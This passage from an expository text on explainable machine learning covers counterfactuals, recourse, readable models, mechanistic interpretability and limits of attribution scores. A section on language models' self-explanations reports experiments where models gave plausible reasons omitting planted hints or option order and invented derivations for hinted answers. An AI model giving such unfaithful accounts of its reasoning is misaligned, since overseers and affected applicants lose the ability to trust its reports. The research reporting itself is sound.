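MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far its values typically lie from their median. Dividing by it puts features with different units, such as pounds and years, on a common scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The four-row loan table doesn't require these methods. If distance is the number of features changed, Ana's nearest approved record is one change away and Ben's is two. Ben's counterfactual includes both of his problems, whereas LIME with a narrow kernel scored both near zero.

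Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a small network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance the answers were absurd, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. The scaled distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, gave usable answers. One Black student would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. Because the search drops unnecessary changes, this is evidence that the network's prediction for the student depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the output depends on.

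The same search can also fail on photographs, by finding pixel changes that flip the network's answer but are too faint for a person to notice, and so explain nothing. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could be considered reliable for images.

### Many valid answers, and who picks one

Only one row of the loan table leads to approval, so Ana and Ben have one counterfactual each. Numerical features usually allow many counterfactuals. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and approves anyone whose total is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Raising the salary to $100,000 would be enough for approval, as would raising the savings to $30,000, or raising the salary to $90,000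 and the savings to $27,000.

Which of these changes is nearest depends on the scale. Suppose each change is divided by the median deviation among the lender's past applicants, which is $40,000 for salaries and $5,000 for savings. The distance is then 25,000/40,000 = 0.625 for the salary increase and 5,000/5,000 = 1 for the savings increase, so the explanation will mention salary. If savings varied twice as much, the savings distance would fall to 0.5 and the explanation would mention savings, for the same person and the same lending rule. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales reflect the spread of the training data and not how much money, time or effort a change would require from the applicant.

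Different algorithms can also give different counterfactuals for the same person. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the bank-account entry and another only "other investments". A third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. Researchers have no agreed way to rank such results. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines beyond checking that the output changes, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses nine axioms to distinguish five types of counterfactual.

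In practice the lender chooses. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, work through the case of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract. Among the changes that would reverse her refusal are these two:

- earning €28,000 and being a man;
- earning €26,000, having a permanent contract and being 31.

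A lender that ranks explanations by the number of features changed must give her the one about gender. A lender that ranks them by ordinary geometric distance on rescaled features can give her the other, which is slightly nearer (1.025 against 1.044). Both rankings are standard, and a lender can look at the results before announcing which one it uses. Hinns and colleagues conclude that outside auditors will rarely detect such a choice, even with full access to the procedure, because harmless variation between explanations is often larger than the effect of picking a convenient one. They recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance.

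Every valid counterfactual is true of the model, so having many of them is not a defect in itself. The problem is letting one party choose among them. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that attribution methods such as SHAP also depend on a choice, that of how to replace missing features, and argues that a single set of scores is not better just because it is simpler. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses letting the applicant query the model repeatedly. She could then ask about gender herself, but only if she already suspected that it mattered. With enough answers, someone could also reconstruct the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies would accept that.

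### From a counterfactual to recourse

A counterfactual explanation may describe a change that a person can't make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, contrasts "should you be of 50 years or younger" with advice to cancel some credit cards. Only the advice about cards is recourse, a change the applicant can make. The sentence about age can still help her argue that the lender discriminates, and a system that filtered out everything she can't change would hide it from her. The form of the sentence also resembles the legal test for a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred.

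Even when impossible changes are removed, the remaining advice can be bad because changing one feature can change another. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man whose lender tells him to earn more. He takes a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the model rejects his application again. The lender may never have told him that length of employment counted. Lenders also retrain their models, so advice can become outdated while an applicant is following it. Wachter and colleagues had argued that a lender should honour a counterfactual as a promise even if its model has since changed.

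Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats features as independent. They defended this for checking a file for mistakes, since an error in one entry need not come with an error in another. They also thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and to explain to lay people. Karimi and colleagues replied that advice about actions always relies on causal assumptions, even if they are unstated. They proposed searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest record, and predicting the consequences of each action with a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes.

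In their example, people save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. The prediction takes three steps:

1. Work out u from the applicant's record: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Apply the action, here a raise of $10,000, which sets the salary to 85,000.
3. Recompute the savings with the same u: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

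The lender's score is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough. The counterfactual that mentions only salary would have required a $25,000 raise. Side effects can also make an action fail. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice growers who follow a counterfactual's recommendation to move to a higher field, where the air is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that making a counterfactual's changes is generally guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others.

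They also tested the idea on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom a model classed as risky, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting until he was 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, recommendations based on the nearest counterfactual required on average 39% more effort than causal ones with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the researchers' own scale of effort and on causal equations they fitted to the same kind of records a lender holds.

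The main weakness of this approach, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the true causal model is rarely known. If the applicant in the example spends her whole raise, her score is 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000 and the lender refuses her again. Researchers have continued to study recourse with uncertain causes, from *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) to *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026). People also have circumstances that lenders don't record. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) cites evidence that in such cases counterfactuals may help little more than reason codes, the stock phrases lenders use to explain refusals. Even successful recourse may change the model's output without making the applicant more likely to repay.

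### Similar cases, prototypes and influential records

Doctors and lawyers often explain a judgement by pointing to an earlier case. Example-based methods similarly explain a model's output by pointing to examples in its data. They do this in three ways, each suited to a different question.

Software that retrieves *similar cases* measures the distance from the new case to every stored one and displays the closest few with their outcomes. Ana might see five past borrowers with steady incomes and high debts, four of whom defaulted. This shows her what happened to people like her, but it reveals something about the model only if the distance reflects how the model represents the cases. Engineers therefore often compare a neural network's internal values for two cases rather than the raw inputs, since two X-rays can differ in most of their pixels and still produce similar internal values.

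*Prototypes* are a few real cases that represent a whole group. One simple procedure fixes their number, say ten, and chooses the ten records that minimize the total distance from every record to its nearest prototype. A reader can see what a typical approved applicant looks like and notice that some kinds of applicant resemble none of the ten. Prototypes do little to explain why the model refused a particular person.

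*Influential training data* are the past records that most affect a given output. The direct way to find them is to delete one record, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Suppose a lender estimates Ana's chance of repaying as the share of matching past borrowers who repaid, and refuses anyone below 50%. Ten borrowers match her and four of them repaid, so her estimate is 40%. Deleting one of the six defaulters raises it to 4/9, or 44%. Now suppose two of the defaults are clerical errors, which no change to Ana's own file would have revealed. If the lender deletes both, her estimate rises to 4/8, or 50%, and she gets the loan.

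Retraining a large network once for every record would take far too long. Influence functions, an older statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern models in 2017, estimate the result instead:

change in error on the case ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(record)

L is the model's error, n is the number of training records, and each ∇L shows how the error on one item would respond to small changes in the weights. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. A large positive result means that deleting the record would make the model do worse on the case. The derivation assumes that training has settled at a well-behaved minimum. Large networks often fail to reach one, so for them the estimates are less trustworthy than retraining.

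### Concepts

A pathologist thinks in terms of scars and swollen vessels, while an image network receives pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) that lets people ask about their own concepts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives typical questions, such as whether the "human" concept mattered to a classification, or which of two concepts mattered more. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, an analyst proceeds as follows:

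1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty of each concept were enough in one of the tests.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the values inside one chosen layer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, points from "random" towards "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's values for the photograph and h turns those values into the zebra score. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
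5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of pictures yields a direction, which may be meaningless. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and discards the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

A TCAV result describes a whole class of images, unlike a heatmap. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "red" mattered when networks classified fire engines and, more worryingly, that "female" mattered for aprons, although the networks had not been trained to recognise gender. They also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. It often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and TCAV showed that in grade 1 images it was responding to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

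The score measures how often a concept raises the output, but not by how much. A concept that adds a trivial amount to the output for every zebra photograph scores 1, the same as one that decides every case. The score also depends on the pictures the analyst uses to represent the concept. When Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" concept and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the executives in the photographs wore suits. An analyst who tested that concept on a hiring model could not tell from the score whether the model was responding to seniority or to clothes.

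## Readable models, network internals and models that explain themselves

SHAP values, counterfactuals and concept scores all describe a trained model from outside. A lender could instead train a model that people can read, which would leave much less to explain. If the task requires a neural network, researchers can trace the calculation inside it. A language model, a network that produces text, will write out reasons for its own output when a user asks.

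### Models that people can read

One of the simplest readable models is a short list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one in full. It comes from records in Broward County, Florida, and predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
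3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and a defence lawyer can see at once that sex makes the difference. The list looks like an official's rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS chose it by minimising

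(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Trying every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists without examining them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

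A decision tree arranges its conditions as branches, and each case follows one path to a prediction. A scoring system adds up points, as many medical risk charts do. One of Rudin's examples uses five items to predict arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, for instance, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

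Additive models are more flexible. They give every feature its own curve and add up the results:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve f₁ might show that risk rises slowly with debts up to a point and then steeply. To explain one prediction, a reader looks up the applicant's value on each curve. The best-known modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees and adds terms for selected pairs of features.

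The loan model shows how pair terms can help. The closest purely additive fit starts at 0.25, adds 0.25 for a steady income or subtracts 0.25 for an unsteady one, and adds 0.25 for low debts or subtracts 0.25 for high ones. It gives the approved applicant 0.75, Ana 0.25 and Ben −0.25, where the correct outputs are 1, 0 and 0. Adding a pair term makes every output exact. The term adds 0.25 when both features are good or both are bad, and subtracts 0.25 when they are mixed. A lender who only needs a yes or no could skip the pair term and approve anyone who scores above 0.5.

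### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should not use a black box with a separate explanation for high-stakes decisions if they can avoid it. Her central argument is a dilemma that Afroogh and colleagues also pose: an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If an explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, the reader doesn't know whether a given case is in the other 10%.

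The dilemma applies mainly to explanations that imitate a whole model, and researchers can measure how far an imitation falls short. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to each feature, then check how well that predictor reproduces the model on new data. They prove that when features are independent, the best possible additive summary comes from a common type of curve that shows the model's average output at each value of a feature. That guarantee fails when features depend on each other, as they do in most real records.

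Rudin's more damaging point is that an explanation can match nearly all of a model's outputs and still use different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused the tool of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule based on race can closely imitate the outputs of a model that never sees race. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions", since they show how outputs vary with features and not how the model reached them.

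Rudin also points out that COMPAS doesn't take account of how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing. Anyone who read the four-line list could see that it leaves this out too. She also objects that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, which gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, against 3% for a model that needs only age, sex and prior offences.

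COMPAS is an awkward example, however, because it is secret rather than a black box in the sense used here. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. Still, the four-line list had similar rates of correct and false predictions on the Broward County data, so the secrecy and the 130 entries brought no measurable improvement. This comparison doesn't show that short lists can match large neural networks.

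Rudin gives a theoretical reason to look for a simple model that is also accurate. With a limited set of records, many different models are usually almost equally accurate. She calls these the Rashomon set and argues that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. This doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given problem. She also says that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them brought significant improvements.

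### How much accuracy readable models give up

DARPA's graph of accuracy against explainability was not based on measurements. Researchers have since measured this relationship many times, mostly on tabular data, where each column represents a meaningful variable, such as income or blood pressure.

Several studies support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) found that readable models scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below the best black boxes on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not.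 Guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

The gap was smaller still in a study of 442,067 Americans who answered a health survey. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack. On their main set of 37 features, the EBM scored 0.8430, the best black box 0.8440, and logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, 0.8405. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the best black box took 19 minutes.

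A broader benchmark, *TabArena*, is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) screened 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks, and tuned every model carefully. They rated the models with Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead over another model means an expected win rate of 91%. The second measure below is the average reduction in error a model would need to match the best method on each dataset.

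| Model | Type | Elo | Error above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | many decision trees combined | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | additive, readable | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | many decision trees combined | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear | weighted sum, readable | 919 | 30.6% |

The EBM's Elo rating is 277 points below the neural network's, which means that the neural network would beat it about 83% of the time. Elo ratings don't account for the margin of each win, so many of those wins may be narrow, but the error column shows that the difference isn't trivial. The EBM did beat random forests, a standard black box.

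The best black boxes have improved since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network trained in advance on artificial tables. It reads a lender's records together with the new application and predicts the outcome in one pass. The company says models of this kind have replaced boosted trees such as LightGBM as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the successor scored 1866 on a later version of the TabArena leaderboard, against 1631 for TabPFN-3. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 41 entries on 142 datasets, with networks of this type at the top and all three linear entries in the bottom five. That ranking doesn't include an EBM, so it doesn't show how far the best readable models now trail.

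Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable therefore holds up well. Her stronger claim, that the differences are often insignificant on tabular data, fits the two medical studies better than the 51 datasets. A lender can't know in advance whether the difference will be significant on its own data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders when the target was a number, but no method led consistently when it was a yes or no, as with repayment, so the lender would have to try several.

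Nearly all the good results also come from additive models, not four-line lists. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pair terms of an EBM are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a simple bell-like shape. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pair terms. Readable models therefore also involve a trade-off, because someone may be able to trace a model's curves without understanding them.

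For images and text, the case for readable models is much weaker. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when an outcome depends on many features acting together, and that decision trees fall behind neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Photographs have both problems, since a single pixel means nothing without its neighbours. Rudin acknowledges the large gains from deep learning in vision and proposes changing the network's design rather than replacing it. One network from her group identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the network it is based on. People can read the sum, but not how the network calculates each similarity. Text lacks even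 a partial substitute, because no list of rules can summarise an arbitrary contract or hold a conversation.

### Black boxes that prove themselves by results

Some researchers would use a black box if it is more accurate than a readable model, and would test it thoroughly. Afroogh and colleagues are as critical of post-hoc explanation as Rudin, but they propose that experts certify a system by checking its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its internal workings. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence that an explanation may produce, from reliance, which should depend on consistent performance. The case for this view is strong. A readable model does not help a patient if it misses their cancer, and doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone knew how they worked.

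This position is closer to Rudin's than it seems. She suggests a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would let organisations use black boxes if they also reported how accurate readable models were on the same task. The two sides disagree only about cases where no readable model is as accurate as the black box, and Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

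Good test results can mislead, though. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave their ten models all 39 available features, every model scored about 0.89, as dozens of earlier studies had reported. Two of the features were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan. Both often follow from heart trouble that doctors have already found, so they are of little use for screening people who have not yet seen a doctor. Without them, every model's score fell by about 0.05. Testing on held-out records couldn't reveal the problem, because those records contained the same two features. Readability didn't prevent it either, since the EBM's score fell as much as the others. Someone had to ask where each feature came from, which requires only a list of the inputs, even with a black box.

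In the same study, the EBM found 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's at one screening threshold. The researchers could see in the model that sex affected predictions partly through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. They edited those terms and adjusted the starting score for each sex, which reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well on both the EBM and a black box, so the repair didn't require a readable model. But readability let the researchers see and record exactly what they had changed.

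Lending models are also hard to certify by their results. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records how often its refusals are mistaken. Even a good average record doesn't show that a particular refusal was correct under the bank's rules.

A readable model at least lets a reviewer compare its rules with the law or the bank's policy, but it doesn't show what causes default. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents one readable method, cautions against treating the method's learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds without checking them against knowledge of the subject. A visible weight may even belong to a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature.

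### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the parts of a trained network combine to produce its outputs. A very small network can compute the loan rule with one internal unit:

h = ReLU(steady + low − 1)

output = h

Here "steady" is 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise, and "low" is 1 for low debts and 0 otherwise. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. An applicant with both advantages gets h = 1 and is approved. Ana gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and Ben gets ReLU(−1) = 0.

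Suppose the network also has a second unit, g, which simply copies "low" but has no connection to the output. A researcher who only watches the network will find that g is 0 for every applicant with high debts, and that all of them are refusals. It looks as though g matters. To find out, the researcher intervenes:

1. Run the network on an approved applicant and save the values of h and g, which are both 1.
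2. Run it on Ana, but overwrite h with the saved 1. Her output changes from 0 to 1.
3. Run it on Ana again and overwrite only g. Her output stays at 0.

This procedure, called activation patching, shows that h drives the output and g does not. Anyone with access to the network can repeat it. Because it intervenes on the network, it provides stronger evidence than a correlation between internal values and outputs.

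However, if the network contained two copies of h and approved anyone who activated either, switching off one copy would change nothing, and a researcher who tested the units one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. The result also covers only the inputs the researcher tried, and a label such as "passes both tests" is the researcher's interpretation and may be wrong for an unusual applicant.

Large networks add another problem. They store more patterns than they have units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the values x in a layer as a sum of directions:

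x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training pushes nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on to zero for any one input. Each direction d then often stands for something recognisable, such as a place or a tone of voice. Researchers call these directions features, the same word they use for items of input, although the directions lie inside the network. Several features that act on one another form a circuit. Because the sum only approximates the original values, researchers test a circuit by changing the corresponding values in the original network and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

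The method works on commercial language models but covers only a small part of them. In his 2025 essay, Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to activate one for Austin. His company had found more than 30 million such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. He also thought there were millions of circuits like the one in the Dallas example, and researchers had traced only a small number of them by hand.

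Research into the internals of the networks that now lead the tabular benchmarks is at an earlier stage. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes itself as the first study of how TabPFN models work internally, and finds interpretable structure in the values passed between layers. This is evidence that the calculation is orderly, but it falls well short of an explanation that a lender could give an applicant.

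Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a successful case of exact causal discovery. That is fair for the network itself, because researchers can see every connection and set any part to any value, which few other scientists can do with what they study. But Karimi adds that people can't follow billions of small components, so researchers need to group them into larger variables that behave in the same way. In the loan network, that would mean replacing the arithmetic with the variable "passes both tests" and checking that changing it always has the same effect as changing h. With this account, a bank could prove that Ana's debts produced her refusal inside the network. The experiment would not test the relation between debts and repayment, because it changes nothing outside the network.

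### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model that reviews loan applications can generate a fluent explanation of why it would refuse Ana. It can do this after giving its answer (a self-explanation) or write out a series of steps before answering (a chain of thought). A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model uses its earlier words as input when generating later ones. But the model generates both kinds of text the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe the calculation that produced the answer.

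Researchers test such accounts by changing a question in a way that might influence the answer, then checking whether the model mentions the change. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. Models often changed their answers and gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order. In other tests, researchers included the correct answer in the question as a hint, and models often invented a derivation for it without acknowledging the hint. Studies of networks' internals have also found models that corrected a mistake internally but left it in their written steps.

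These experiments are convincing evidence that a model's account can leave out something that affected its answer, because the researchers know what they planted and can see that it changed the answer. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which the researcher changes the factors that the chain of thought gives as decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as that explanation implies. If the model gives Ana's debts as its reason for refusing her application, it should treat the same application differently when her debts are low. This test can expose a false reason, but it can't find a true reason missing from the explanation, such as Ana's surname or postcode.

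The most favourable recent evidence for self-explanations is that they help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other language models could predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a case, with and without the model's explanation. Explanations from every model tested raised the share of correct predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which cut prediction errors by between 11.0% and 36.5%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion. The weakest models gave the least faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not reliably more faithful, and more reasoning helped little.

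So the explanations contain real information about how a model behaves, but even for the best models, about two-thirds of the predictors' errors remained. This result is compatible with the tests that planted hints, because an explanation may correctly report that a model gives weight to debts, and so improve most predictions, yet leave out the hint that decided one particular answer. Such explanations can help an engineer learn a model's general tendencies, but without further tests, an applicant can't rely on one to learn what decided her own case.

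Models also produce statements about their own state, such as "I'm uncertain". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests these statements by changing how a situation is worded while keeping the model's functional state the same. Accurate reports should stay the same, but the models' reports changed with the wording.

Some researchers doubt that any of the existing tests suit self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that standard tests of faithfulness assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often give different outputs, and their explanations vary between runs too. Suppose a model refuses Ana's application in 12 of 20 runs with her real debts, and in 9 of 20 runs with low debts. A difference that small could easily be chance. A reviewer who ran each version only once might see a refusal and then an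 approval, and conclude that her debts caused the refusal.

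## What mathematical analysis shows about attribution scores

SHAP values and integrated gradients have exact definitions, so researchers can prove, without experiments, which conclusions the scores support. Most of the proofs concern two conclusions that readers are likely to draw: that a feature's score shows how the model would respond if the feature changed, and that a high-scoring feature is related to the target.

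### Two models with the same score

Suppose debts can take any value from 0 to 10 and Ana owes 5. The lender compares her with two reference applicants, one who owes nothing and one who owes 10. It uses one of the two models below, which award points for debts alone:

| Debts | 0 | 4 | 5 (Ana) | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 80 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

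Both models give Ana 40 points and the reference applicants an average of 60. SHAP scores must add up to the difference, and debts are the only feature, so debts score −20 under either model. But if Ana paid off one unit of debt, she would rise to 50 points under model A and fall to 30 under model B. She can't tell from her score of −20 which would happen.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. An analyst sees the scores for one case, but not the model, and must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near that case, such as "a small repayment would help" and "a small repayment would hurt". They measure the analyst's performance by the chance of answering correctly when the first hypothesis is true and the chance when the second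 is true, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, while always answering "help" gives 100% and 0%. Any way of guessing without the scores gives two figures that add up to 100%. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no way of reading its scores can guarantee a higher total. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal averages are both complete and linear.

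The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that a model can behave in either way near the case, whatever it does further away. Even moderately sized neural networks meet this condition. Second, the baseline must include cases outside that neighbourhood. If the lender compared Ana only with an applicant who owes 4, her debts would score −10 under model A and +10 under model B, so the sign would distinguish the two models.

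The proof builds pairs of models like A and B. The two models behave in opposite ways near the case, but the proof adjusts their outputs further away, where the other baseline cases lie, until both have the same average. Completeness then requires both models to get the same score. Linearity extends this to many features. If a model adds up one curve per feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature from its own curve, so the same adjustment works on every curve. An analyst who sees identical scores must answer the same way for both models, and is therefore right about one exactly as often as wrong about the other.

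The same reasoning applies to checking whether a model ignores a feature. A third model might give 80 points for no debts and 40 for any debts from 4 to 10. Ana's debts would again score −20, even though small changes to them would not change her points. A score of zero is no more reliable, because a model can respond sharply to small repayments and still give Ana exactly the baseline average.

The plain gradient does distinguish models A and B, since the slope at 5 is −10 in one and +10 in the other. The gradient isn't a complete attribution method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But a network's slope may change sign a short distance from the input being explained.

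A theorem about the worst-case model might matter little for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and integrated gradients on eight datasets. Both methods often did little better than guessing. This is more worrying than the theorem alone, because nobody had designed the tested networks to mislead.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To check whether one small repayment would help Ana, the analyst can run the model once with her debts set to 4, but this tests only that amount. To check a range of repayments, the analyst can try amounts at random. If at least 1% of the amounts in the range would help, 300 random tries will miss all of them less than 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

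Stricter guarantees require more runs. One example needed about 20,000, four times as many as the 2016 LIME test that took under three seconds on a laptop. The computation is therefore modest for one or two features, but it grows quickly if the analyst wants to search every combination of changes to dozens of them.

Anyone with access to the model can also check the results of repeated runs, as they can check a counterfactual. But Ana needs the lender to grant her access, and the runs show only what the model would do.

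### How simple a model has to be

Linear models escape the theorem because nobody can bend a straight line far from the case without also changing it nearby. For a weighted sum, the marginal SHAP score of a feature is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

In a linear model, if applicants owe 3 on average and Ana's debts of 5 score −4, the weight on debt is −4/(5 − 3) = −2 for every applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, says that marginal Shapley values in general show how the prediction would change if a feature were set to its baseline value. This is true for a linear model, but Ana's scores showed that it is not true for the original loan table.

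The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP or any method that isn't complete, such as LIME. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) have since covered more methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, using a different definition. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed output for the case. The explanation then rules out the models that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation uninformative if, for every finite sample of other applicants, the remaining models can still produce every pattern of outputs that the original ones could. The user learns nothing from such an explanation about how the model treats those applicants.

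Gradients are provably uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, and marginal SHAP is provably uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose curves may have any number of steps. These models are the best case for SHAP, since each score is exactly the height of one curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, but the curve can still do anything at other values. More explanations don't help, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still treat the next applicant in any way.

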